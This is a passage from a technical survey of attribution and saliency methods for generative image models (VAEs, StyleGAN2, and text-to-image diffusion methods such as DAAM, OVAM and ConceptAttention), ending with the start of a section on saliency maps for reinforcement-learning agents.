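The maps for "eyeglasses" highlighted the correct region of the face but did not highlight dark glasses. To find out why, Brocki and Chung inserted squares into the photographs, black in one experiment and blue in another. Each experiment used 20,000 images, half of them with a square. The concept score clearly separated the images with a square from those without, for both colours. The map highlighted the blue square, but only parts of the black square's edges.

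A square could be missing from the map because the latent doesn't encode it, or because the gradient calculation from the score back to the pixels loses it. The scores are computed from the latents alone and still differ between the images, so the gradient calculation must be at fault. An analyst who looked only at the map would probably have concluded that the VAE doesn't encode black squares.

In a follow-up, *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) traced Rectified Gradient's failure to its final step, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value 0, so its attribution is also 0. They trained a classifier that detected black squares with 99.8% accuracy, and Rectified Gradient still scored every pixel inside the squares as 0. Without the multiplication, the squares appeared on the map, and so did dark glasses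 in the VAE. Rescaling the pixel values to run from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ doesn't help, because mid-grey pixels then have the value 0, so the method neglected grey owls instead.

The multiplication does have a rationale, though. It measures contributions relative to a black image, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline, and a black square adds nothing to a black image. Measuring the square's contribution requires a baseline that isn't black where the square is, such as the same photograph without the square.

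Removing the multiplication may not remove the whole bias. In experiments on image classifiers, *Feature salience* (2026) found that every method tested except Deconvolution gave much lower attributions to darkened features than to brightened ones, whatever the classifiers had learned.

### From pixels to latents

Concept saliency maps show which pixels the encoder depends on. They don't involve the decoder, which may use the same latents differently. For example, an encoder could detect a smile from the teeth alone, while adding the smile vector to a latent could also change the cheeks and eyes in the decoder's output. Explaining the decoder therefore requires a separate attribution, from latents to pixels. This is also the only direction available for a basic GAN, which has no encoder.

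An analyst may want to explain a representation without having a concept in mind. For this case, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use the representation itself as the reference. If $f$ is the encoder and $x$ the image, their score for any other input $\tilde{x}$ is

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle$$

which is the dot product of the two representations. The first factor stays fixed while the attribution method varies $\tilde{x}$.

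Consider an encoder with two pixels and two latents, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 - x_1$. The input $(3, 1)$ has the representation $(4, -2)$, so the score is

$$4(\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2) - 2(\tilde{x}_2 - \tilde{x}_1) = 6\tilde{x}_1 + 2\tilde{x}_2$$

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the pixels attributions of 18 and 2, which sum to 20, the squared length of $(4, -2)$. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove more generally that if the underlying method is complete and linear in the function it explains, the attributions sum to the squared length of the representation minus a constant for the baseline.

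A plain gradient of the score gives zero attribution to a pixel that changes the representation's direction but not its length, because at $\tilde{x} = x$ the gradient of $g_x$ is half the gradient of the squared length of $f(x)$. For the input $(3, 0)$, the representation is $(3, -3)$ and the score is $6\tilde{x}_1$, so the second pixel gets zero attribution even though changing it would change both latents. If a model rescales all its representations to length 1, the plain gradient is zero for every pixel. Integrated Gradients can still work in that case because it starts from a baseline with a different representation.

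Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. In deletion tests, masking the features with the highest attributions moved the representation much further than masking random ones, and label-free Integrated Gradients did best on all three models. They also compared encoders trained on the same digits to reconstruct images, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify digits. The attribution maps correlated at only 0.31 to 0.44 between tasks. Comparing two encoders trained on the same task would show how much of this disagreement is due to chance in training.

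A location encoder turns latitude and longitude into a vector that should match the vectors of images from that place. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) attributes the similarity between a location's vector and an image's vector to the image's pixels, using a method that needs an "empty" input for comparison. Since every location is valid, the paper uses the north pole, which is rare or absent in most of the training data, as the empty location. A different choice could change the attribution map.

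*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) attributes a sample's position in latent space to training examples instead of pixels. It describes earlier work as applying influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example, only to supervised models. This overlooks Crabbé and van der Schaar, who had already adapted influence functions to models trained without labels, though not for contrastive training, which compares pairs of inputs.

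### One map per latent variable

Another approach draws a separate map for each latent variable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, sample a latent vector from the encoder's distribution and compute, for each latent $z_i$,

$$M^i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

$A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map in the encoder's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid showing where the network found some pattern. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of $z_i$ with respect to that grid, averaged over its positions. Averaging the maps $M^i$ gives one map for the whole latent vector.

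Liu and colleagues used a related map to locate anomalies. They trained a VAE only on normal images, then scored each new image by summing its latent means and computed a map from that score in the same way. With a VAE trained on the digit 1, the map for a 7 highlighted the horizontal bar. Results on photographs of manufacturing defects were mixed. For cables, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect) was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the best of four other methods. For wood, it was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for the best other method.

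Maps for single latents seem most useful when the latent space is disentangled, meaning that each latent controls one property of the image, such as a shape's position or size. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether disentangled latents depend on separate pixels, using 120 VAEs on each of two datasets and varying $\beta$, a training parameter that encourages disentanglement. If they did, a higher $\beta$ should have made the latents' maps less alike. On handwritten digits the correlation between maps hardly fell (rank correlation with $\beta$ of $-0.15$), and on simple shapes it rose ($0.43$). Their explanation is that an encoder can determine both the position and the size of a shape from its edges, so two latents can represent different properties and have nearly the same map.

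Liu and colleagues had instead trained a VAE with a penalty for overlap between the maps of different latents. Its best disentanglement score on the same shapes dataset was about 0.90, against 0.82 without the penalty. So separating the maps during training can help separate the properties, but overlapping maps don't show that the latents are entangled.

### From latents to pixels

Attribution from a latent to the pixels treats each pixel as a separate output. A map of $\partial x_p / \partial z_i$ over all pixels $p$ shows where the image changes when latent $i$ is changed slightly. The map's values needn't sum to any particular total, because each one describes a different output.

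Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) computed such maps for StyleGAN2 in *StyleSpace Analysis*. This GAN turns random noise $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ of 512 numbers, then turns $w$ into style parameters, most of which each scale a single feature map in the generator. In the face model they studied, 6,048 style parameters control feature maps, and another 3,040 control the conversion to colours.

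"StyleSpace Analysis" computed a gradient map for every style parameter in each of 1,000 generated images and used a segmentation network to label regions such as hair and mouth. It kept the strongest part of each gradient map, matched in size to a region, and measured how much the two overlapped. A parameter counted as local if the same region had the most overlap in the majority of images, and the next most frequent region had the most overlap at most half as often. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 parameters (31%) were local, compared with 15% in a model of cars and 8% in a model of bedrooms. None of the colour parameters were local.

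A gradient describes only small changes, so Wu and colleagues also changed individual parameters by larger amounts and examined the resulting images. Separate parameters controlled whether an ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring. Among the ten most local parameters for each region, between four and ten controlled a meaningful property, though Wu and colleagues decided themselves what counted as meaningful. Changing parameters is a more direct check than deleting pixels from a photograph, because the generator produces the complete edited image.

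They also searched for parameters that control a given attribute, using a method related to concept vectors. They compared the mean style parameters of images with the attribute to the mean of all generated images, and ranked the parameters by how consistently they differed. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one parameter that controlled the attribute on its own. They found none for the other ten, including "young" and "chubby", so a list of single-parameter attributions would miss those attributes.

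More recent work focuses on interventions. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) change a VAE's inputs, latents and internal activations, and define measures of how strong and specific the effects are. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) extends this kind of framework to tabular data and argues that interpretability methods developed for images fail on such data.

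For GANs, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, define the effect of a group of latents on a concept as

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\, m(G(z + \delta)) - m(G(z)) \,\big]$$

where $G$ is the generator, $\delta$ shifts only the chosen latents, and $m$ measures how strongly the concept appears in the output. They treat latents with a small average effect as merely correlated with the concept. But a shift that adds glasses to half the faces and removes them from the other half would average to zero, despite a large effect on every image. Averaging the size of the change instead of its signed value would avoid this.

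### Rotating the latent space

A latent variable's attribution score depends on the axes of the latent space, which are partly arbitrary. For example, rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged. If the latents come from this distribution, rotating them after the encoder and reversing the rotation before the decoder changes neither the reconstructions nor the distribution of newly generated images. But each latent variable is now a weighted sum of the old ones, so it has a different attribution.

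In the two-pixel encoder above, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 - x_1$ with

$$h'_1 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\, x_1, \qquad h'_2 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\, x_2$$

Each latent now depends on one pixel instead of both. Likewise, in the decoder, moving $h_1$ alone alters both pixels, while moving $h'_1$ alone alters only the first. The table gives the gradient of four scores with respect to the two pixels at the input $(3, 1)$.

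| Score | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | $(1, 1)$ | $(1.41, 0)$ |
| Second latent | $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1.41)$ |
| Sum of the latents | $(0, 2)$ | $(1.41, 1.41)$ |
| Label-free score | $(6, 2)$ | $(6, 2)$ |

Rotating the latent space doesn't change the label-free score because rotations preserve dot products, as Crabbé and van der Schaar prove. The concept score doesn't change either, since the concept vector rotates along with the latents. Stretching the latent space does change both scores. If one latent is multiplied by 10 and the decoder divides it by 10, its contribution to either dot product becomes 100 times larger. A VAE's training discourages such stretching by pulling the latents towards a standard normal distribution, but a plain autoencoder has no such constraint.

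Liu and colleagues locate anomalies using the sum of the latent means, which depends on the choice of latent axes. This sum can also miss an anomaly. For example, the means $(3, -3)$ sum to zero even though they are far from the centre of the normal distribution. The squared length of the mean vector would avoid both problems. Its gradient is twice that of the label-free score, so a label-free gradient map of the means could also serve as an anomaly map.

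Combining the maps of all latents doesn't generally remove the dependence on the choice of latent axes. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) computes a map for each component of a representation, then takes the mean, the mean absolute value or the variance at each pixel. All three can change when the latent space is rotated, and opposite signs also cancel in the mean. The sum of squared gradients would stay the same under rotation.

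Some models do favour particular axes. A VAE's encoder usually gives each latent its own variance and no correlation with the others. Rotating the latents tends to introduce correlations, which such an encoder can't represent, so training may favour one set of axes. Training still doesn't fix the sign of each latent, because reversing the sign of $z_i$ and reversing it back in the decoder leaves the images unchanged. But because of the ReLU in Liu and colleagues' formula, the map for $z_i$ would then highlight regions that were blank before, and the regions it used to highlight would be blank.

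The axes of StyleGAN2's style parameters are less arbitrary than those of the intermediate vector $w$. Each style parameter scales a particular feature map, and the generator then processes the maps with nonlinear units, so rotating the parameters would generally change the image. The linear layers that follow $w$, however, could undo any rotation of it. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues measured a disentanglement of 0.75 for the style parameters and only 0.54 for $w$. They give a similar explanation, which is that a coordinate of $w$ affects all the feature maps in a layer at once, whereas a style parameter affects one.

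## Which words shape which parts of a generated image

A GAN generates an image in a single pass, so mapping one latent variable's effect on all the pixels takes little computation. A text-to-image diffusion model runs its denoising network dozens of times, using the prompt at every step. Someone who types "monkey with hat walking" may want to know which pixels each word influenced.

### The cost of gradients

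Standard backpropagation computes the gradient of one output number with respect to every input. A map of all pixels therefore needs a separate backward calculation for each pixel, going back through every denoising step. For a 512 by 512 pixel image and 30 steps, this comes to about 7.9 million backward passes through the network. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) rejected gradients for this reason. It also rejected methods that alter the input, because even minor changes produced significantly different images in pilot experiments. If deleting "hat" from a prompt for a monkey in a hat also moves the monkey, comparing the two images pixel by pixel doesn't isolate the hat.

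The amount of computation gradients require depends on the question. To explain a single number, such as the average brightness of one region, one backward calculation through the 30 steps gives the gradient for every word. Forward-mode differentiation instead carries derivatives from the inputs to the outputs. Each run gives the effect on every pixel of a small change to one word's embedding, so a ten-word prompt needs ten runs. A limitation that is harder to avoid is that gradients measure only the effects of small changes, which makes them a poor guide to what the image would look like without a word.

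### Adding up attention weights

Tang and colleagues used numbers that the model computes anyway. In a cross-attention layer, each image position has a query vector, and each prompt token has a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares the query with every key to compute a weight for each token:

$$F_k[x, y] = \text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{q_{xy} \cdot k_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax makes the weights at each position sum to 1 over the tokens. The layer outputs the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

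Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), works as follows:

1. Generate the image and store the weights for word $k$ from every cross-attention layer, every attention head (one of several parallel copies within a layer) and every denoising step.
2. Enlarge each grid of weights to the size of the image. The grids differ in size because the denoising network, a U-Net, first shrinks the image and then enlarges it again.
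3. Add the enlarged grids together.

The result is

$$D_k[x, y] = \sum_{t} \sum_{i} \sum_{\ell} \tilde{F}^{(i)}_{t,k,\ell}[x, y]$$

where $t$ runs over the steps, $i$ over the layers and $\ell$ over the heads, and the tilde marks an enlarged grid. To get a yes-or-no mask, the analyst keeps the pixels where $D_k$ is at least some fraction $\tau$ of its maximum. The whole procedure requires no gradients and no further runs of the model.

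DAAM uses the weights but ignores the value vectors. Suppose two words both have a weight of 0.05 at some position, but one's value vector has length 10 and the other's has length 1. The first word adds a vector of length 0.5 to the layer's output and the second adds one of length 0.05, yet DAAM scores them equally.

### Why overlap with an object is not evidence of cause

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and another 100 after randomly swapping nouns between captions to create unlikely scenes. For each countable noun, they outlined the object by hand and compared the outline with DAAM's mask. They measured the overlap by intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together.

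With $\tau = 0.4$, DAAM's mean overlap was 60.7% on the ordinary captions and 58.3% on the unlikely ones. On the ordinary captions, a mask covering the whole image scored 21.1%, and STEGO, a segmentation network trained without labels, scored 53.6%. CLIPSeg, which was trained on labelled masks, scored 71.6%.

Three raters scored each map on a five-point scale for words that have no clear outline, such as "running". The sample included 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech. Six parts of speech had enough words that the raters didn't consider too abstract. Average ratings for these six ran from 3.4 to 4.2, with nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

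These tests show that DAAM's maps are plausible and locate objects fairly well. But CLIPSeg located the objects better, even though it played no part in generating the images, so a high overlap can't show that a method has found what caused an object to appear. The tests therefore don't prove DAAM's correctness, although Tang and colleagues conclude that they do.

Another of their experiments used 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52% of images when they belonged to the same category and in 61% when they did not. DAAM's maps for the two words overlapped by 46.7% in the first group and 22.9% in the second. Images with a high overlap were much less likely to contain both objects, so DAAM is useful for spotting missing objects, whether or not the overlap causes them to be missing.

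They also changed single words. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture. When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden" while keeping the attention weights of the original prompt, the shed turned wooden as well. Changing a word and observing the result is better evidence of influence than overlap is, but they did this for only a few prompts.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

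DAAM can only map words that are in the prompt. Open-vocabulary attention maps (OVAM) remove this restriction. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, store the queries from the original generation and compare them with the keys of a second text, the attribution prompt. If $Q_{i,t}$ are the stored queries and $K'_i$ the new keys, the map for token $k$ of the attribution prompt is

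$$D_k = \sum_{i,t,h} \text{resize}\big(A_{h,k}(Q_{i,t}, K'_i)\big)$$

where $A$ computes the attention weights and $h$ runs over the heads. If the two prompts are the same, the result is the DAAM map. If the image came from "monkey with hat walking" and the attribution prompt is "mouth", the map highlights the monkey's mouth.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues report an overlap of 70.4% for OVAM and 66.2% for DAAM on images from simple prompts, and 58.2% for OVAM and 48.4% for DAAM on images from COCO captions. OVAM's advantage comes entirely from post-processing, which sharpens the masks with the model's self-attention weights and the edges in the image. Without it, the two methods have the same scores. The maps themselves improve when a token's embedding is adjusted until its map matches a hand-drawn mask on one training image per object class. With post-processing, these optimized tokens reached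 82.5% and 69.2%.

OVAM is even clearer evidence than CLIPSeg that a good map needn't reflect influence. The word "mouth" wasn't in the prompt, and the optimized tokens were made after the image, so neither can have affected it. Yet their maps look like those of words that were in the prompt, and the optimized tokens' maps have the best overlap of all. The maps show which image positions have queries similar to a token's key.

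That is enough for some purposes. *BiasMap* (2025) uses OVAM to look for hidden social biases in generated images by mapping concepts that may be missing from the prompt. It examines whether the model associates a concept with a region, which can be true even if no word caused the association.

### Diffusion transformers

Newer image generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes prompt tokens and image patches in the same attention layers. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) adapts the U-Net approach to these models by taking only the part of the joint attention map that connects text with image patches and averaging it over layers.

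A U-Net receives the same word embeddings at every layer, but the transformer updates them from layer to layer, using both the image and the other words. This complicates attribution because, in a late layer, the vector at the position of "hat" may contain information about the rest of the picture. An analyst also can't map a new word by adding it to the prompt, because that would change the image.

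Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, add separate concept tokens, such as "dragon" or "sky", that can receive information from the image patches and from each other. The image patches and prompt tokens ignore them, so the image stays the same. In each layer, the score for an image patch and a concept is the dot product of their attention outputs, the vectors that the layer produces after mixing the values:

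$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x \, o_c^\top)$$

The softmax makes the concepts compete for each patch, and the final map is an average over layers.

Helbling and colleagues tested this on real photographs by adding noise to each one, running it through Flux and comparing the maps with annotated outlines. On 4,276 images from ImageNet-Segmentation, the overlap was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for Flux's cross-attention weights and 64.6% for DAAM with an older model, Stable Diffusion XL. On photographs with several kinds of object, the overlap was 51.4%, compared with 27.0% for the cross-attention weights and 11.0% for DAAM. Much of the improvement comes from using attention outputs instead of attention weights.

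These results show that Flux's internal vectors distinguish objects well. They can't show what made Flux generate a given image, because Flux didn't generate the photographs and the concept tokens can't affect its output. So a ConceptAttention map is a saliency map of where the model represents a concept, not an attribution, which would measure contributions to an output.

### Reference images

Some diffusion models are conditioned on an image instead of text. A virtual try-on model, for example, takes one photograph of a shirt and one of a person, and generates an image of the person wearing the shirt. *I²AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) computes attention maps for such models in two directions. One map shows where in the generated image the model used the reference image, and the other shows which parts of the reference image it used. The method can also map the reference patches that a single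 generated patch attended to, for example to check whether the model copied a logo from the right place.

The formula for the first map averages the attention weights at each position over all reference patches. With a standard softmax, those weights sum to 1 at every position, so the map would have the same value everywhere. The published maps vary, so the computation must differ from the formula. The maps for a single patch don't have this problem because they don't average over patches.

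Park and Jang also introduce IMACS, a score for how well attention stays inside the relevant mask, such as the outline of the shirt. It is the attention inside the mask minus three times the attention outside it. They report that the score agrees with image quality, but they compared only three models, too few to establish a correlation when the results are so mixed. StableVITON came first on IMACS and on most measures of quality. The model that Park and Jang trained themselves came second on IMACS, first on one quality measure and last on another.

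### Swapping the end-of-text tokens

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a prompt's words or the tokens after them determine the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, which encodes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The start-of-text token is therefore encoded identically for every prompt, while an end-of-text token can hold information about the whole prompt. The model also pads short prompts with copies of the end-of-text token, adding more than 70 after "a blue bird".

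For each of 3,000 pairs of prompts, Yi and colleagues kept the encoded words of one prompt, such as "a blue bird", and attached the encoded end-of-text tokens of the other, such as "a brown chair". They then used two scores to measure how well the image matched each prompt. CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. BLIP-VQA is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" for questions such as "a blue bird?".

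They repeated the experiment, swapping only the keys or only the values of the end-of-text tokens. The table shows how well the images match the prompt that supplied the words and the prompt that supplied the end-of-text tokens.

| Swapped part | CLIPScore, words | CLIPScore, end tokens | BLIP-VQA, words | BLIP-VQA, end tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.236 | 0.276 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
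| Values only | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys only | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

With a full swap of the end-of-text tokens, the images matched those tokens better than the words before them, and a third measure gave the same result (0.72 against 0.65). For comparison, images from unaltered prompts had a CLIPScore of 0.311. The object and its shape usually followed the end-of-text tokens, but a colour or texture from the words often survived.

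In a related test, Yi and colleagues replaced the encoded words with zeros and kept the prompt's end-of-text tokens. CLIPScore fell only from 0.311 to 0.300. When they replaced the end-of-text tokens instead, the score fell to 0.241.

The last two rows of the table matter most for DAAM. Swapping only the keys, which help determine the attention weights, left the image matching its words as well as usual. Swapping only the values had most of the effect of a full swap. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the start-of-text token, which takes more than 90% of the attention weight, so altering the other keys changes little. DAAM leaves out the values, which carry the content that reaches the image.

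After a swap, each word's attention map had the outline of the object that the end-of-text tokens had produced. The map for "chair" could thus outline something that was not a chair, and an analyst who saw only this map would credit "chair" with an object that came from the other prompt.

Words can still matter in normal use despite the experiment's result, because the end-of-text tokens get their information from them. "Chair" can influence the image both directly and through those tokens. DAAM's map for "chair" includes only the weights at the word's own position, so it misses the indirect effect, just as the prompt-conditioned setting for language models missed the effect of "dog" through "chien". The indirect effect may also explain why the background changed in Tang and colleagues' wooden shed example. Changing "rusty" to "wooden" also changes the end-of-text tokens, so the adjective's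 broad map may not be the cause.

The number of end-of-text tokens also contributes to their influence. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt, leaving room for fewer end-of-text tokens, the images matched the words more closely. The tokens' influence is therefore likely to be weaker for long prompts. It may also differ in models with other text encoders. Flux, for example, takes its prompt tokens from T5, an encoder in which every token's encoding can depend on the whole prompt.

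*The Cow of Rembrandt* (2025) uses DAAM to measure how content words and style words influence different regions of generated paintings. The swap experiment is a reason to read such results as differences in where attention goes, and to test any claim about influence by changing the words in the prompt.

### Information between a word and a pixel

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, measure how much more probable an image becomes when the model knows the prompt. They add noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x$, which gives a noisy image $x_\alpha$, and let the model predict the noise twice, once with the prompt $y$ and once without it. For an ideal denoiser,

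$$\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) = \frac{1}{2} \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \Big[ \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\alpha) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\alpha \mid y) \rVert^2 \Big] \, d\alpha$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. A prompt that describes the image well makes the noise easier to predict, which reduces the second error.

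A squared error is a sum over pixels, so the right side splits into one term for each pixel of the smaller, compressed image on which Stable Diffusion works. The terms add up exactly to the left side, which gives a form of completeness with the empty prompt as the baseline. To measure a single word, Kong and colleagues compare the predictions from the prompt with and without that word.

For the maps, they replace the difference of squared errors with the squared difference between the two predictions:

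$$\frac{1}{2} \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \Big[ \big(\hat{\epsilon}(x_\alpha) - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\alpha \mid y)\big)_j^2 \Big] \, d\alpha$$

for pixel $j$. Averaged over images, the two versions agree, and the second is less noisy. However, it has no sign. Suppose that the true noise at a pixel is 1.0 and that the model predicts 0.6 without the word and 0.9 with it. The word reduces the squared error by $0.16 - 0.01 = 0.15$, and the squared difference is 0.09. If the predictions are the other way round, the word increases the error by 0.15, but the squared difference is still 0.09. The map can therefore show where a word matters, but not whether it makes the pixel more or less probable.

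This measure is closer to influence than attention is, because the same difference steers the generation. Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, which computes the noise estimate at each step as

$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t) + w \, \big(\hat{\epsilon}(x_t \mid y) - \hat{\epsilon}(x_t)\big)$$

with a weight $w$ that is often 7.5. If a prompt leaves the prediction at some pixel unchanged, it has no direct effect there at that step, whatever the attention weights are. This also covers the route through the end-of-text tokens, since the comparison encodes the prompt again without the word.

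Kong and colleagues compared the information measure with attention maps by editing prompts. They changed a word in the captions of real photographs from COCO and had the model edit each image to match. Changing the word altered the image in one of their examples but had little effect in another, and only the information measure reflected this difference. They also found that this measure located adjectives, adverbs and verbs better than attention did, although neither matched the outlines of objects exactly.

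A low value shows that removing a word has little effect on the model's predictions, but replacing the word could still change the image. In "a striped zebra", removing "striped" may hardly change the predictions because zebras have stripes anyway, while replacing it with "spotted" could change the image. The measure also describes how the model responds to a finished image with fresh noise added, not the steps by which it generated that image.

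*DiffusionPID* (2024) extends the method to two phrases and one pixel. It separates the information the two phrases share from what each provides alone, which helps detect redundancy that a single-word score would miss.

### Networks with exact contributions

B-cos networks restrict the model itself so that its output is an exact sum of contributions. A B-cos unit with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 computes

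$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; w^\top x$$

for an input $x$ and a constant $B > 1$. The first factor is a single number, so for any given input the unit multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds the results. A network built entirely from such input-dependent linear layers can therefore be written as $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, and the contribution of feature $i$ is its coefficient times $x_i$. B-cos diffusion models, which appeared in 2025, use this property to divide the output among the prompt tokens. The cost is lower image quality than that of conventional diffusion models.

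More than one set of contributions can sum exactly to the output. The function $x_1 x_2 + x_1$ from the first section equals 8 at $(2, 3)$. Writing it as $(x_2 + 1) \cdot x_1$ gives all 8 to the first feature, while writing it as $1 \cdot x_1 + x_1 \cdot x_2$, with $x_1$ as the coefficient of $x_2$, gives 2 to the first feature and 6 to the second. A B-cos network's architecture determines which division is used. Because the coefficients depend on the whole input, removing a token can also change the other tokens' contributions. A token's contribution is therefore not a prediction of the effect of removing it.

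The sum also covers only one pass through the denoising network, so it leaves out the prompt's earlier influence on the partly denoised image. A token with a small contribution at a late step may have determined the layout much earlier.

### When layout and detail are fixed

Diffusion models settle the layout of an image in the early steps and fill in the details later. Yi and colleagues explain this with the frequencies that make up an image, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine texture. In natural images, the low frequencies are much stronger, while the added noise is equally strong at all frequencies.

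Suppose a low-frequency component of the image has 100 times the power of the noise, and a high-frequency component has the same power as the noise. The noisy image contains a fraction $\bar{\alpha}$ of the image's power and a fraction $1 - \bar{\alpha}$ of the noise's power. The low-frequency component exceeds the noise once $100\bar{\alpha} > 1 - \bar{\alpha}$, or when $\bar{\alpha}$ passes about 0.01. The high-frequency component exceeds it only when $\bar{\alpha} > 0.5$. Denoising raises $\bar{\alpha}$ from near 0 to 1, so the shapes emerge long before the texture.

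The prompt also has most of its effect in the early steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, Yi and colleagues dropped the prompt for the last 30 and got nearly the same images as when they kept it throughout, with a CLIP similarity of 0.97 (1 would mean identical vectors). Dropping it for the last 40 steps reduced the similarity to 0.84. Swapped end-of-text tokens still had most of their effect when they were present only in the first few steps.

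The step at which the prompt stops mattering depends on the model. With another image generator, PixArt-Alpha, and the same sampling procedure, dropping the prompt for the last 30 steps reduced the similarity to 0.74, and the images matched their prompts much less well.

This timing is another problem for DAAM, which counts all steps equally. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt hardly affects the image during 30 of the 50 steps it sums. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues still got the best overlap with objects when they included every step. The object is already in place by the late steps, so the attention weights can follow its outline closely even though the word no longer has much influence on it.

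To apply occlusion to the denoising steps, an analyst covers random patches of the partly denoised image at one step, lets the model finish, and scores each region by how much covering it changes the result. Repeating this at several steps gives a sequence of saliency maps. These maps show which regions of the intermediate image, rather than which words, the rest of the generation depends on. As in deletion tests, the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

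Attention maps from the early steps can help predict the quality of an image, whether or not they show causes. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that the map for an object's name quickly settles on a compact region when the model is going to render the object well. When the map stays scattered or keeps shifting between steps, the object tends to come out badly. A program can use this pattern to abandon images that are likely to be poor before finishing them.

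## Saliency maps for reinforcement-learning policies

Unlike an image generator, which stops once the picture is finished, a reinforcement-learning agent keeps acting, and each action changes what it observes next. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, a sequence of the agent's interactions with the environment, or one action in one situation. Most saliency maps for agents belong to the last group because each map covers a single observation, such as one video game frame.

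### Several maps of the same frame

For an observation $s$, an analyst can explain the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ or the logit of one action $a$, or the change in all the logits together. An analyst can also explain the value estimate $V(s)$ or the Q-value $Q(s, a)$, which is the estimated future reward for taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. The difference $Q(s, a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of $a$, which measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average action.

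These scores can give different maps of the same frame. Suppose the Q-values for steering left and right are 10 and 8, and hiding a distant car raises them to 12 and 10. A map of either Q-value highlights the car. If the action probabilities stay the same, $V$ also rises by 2, so a map of $V$ highlights the car too. A map of the advantage does not, because hiding the car raises the expected return of both actions equally and doesn't change which one is better.

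In an early example, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained networks with two output streams, one for the value and one for the advantage, and drew a saliency map for each stream on frames from the racing game Enduro. According to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), the value map highlighted the road, while the advantage stream responded strongly when a crash was about to happen.

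Those maps used Jacobian saliency, the name in this field for the plain gradient of an output with respect to the pixels. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) apply it to the Q-value of the chosen action, $\partial Q(s, a) / \partial s$. One backward pass gives the whole map, but in their example from the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, the map showed only a vague region, and they couldn't tell from it why the agent moved right.

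### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest that gradient maps are hard to interpret because changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real game frame. Their method instead blurs a small region of the frame, which makes the position of a ball or paddle less certain without adding a new object.

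Their agents use an actor-critic design, in which one network outputs both the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic). The method has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy $A$ of the current frame $I$.
2. Choose a position $(i, j)$ and mix the two images using a mask $M$ that is close to 1 at that position and fades to 0 around it:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

3. Run the network on $I'$ and compare its outputs with those for $I$.
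4. Repeat for other positions, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the frame.

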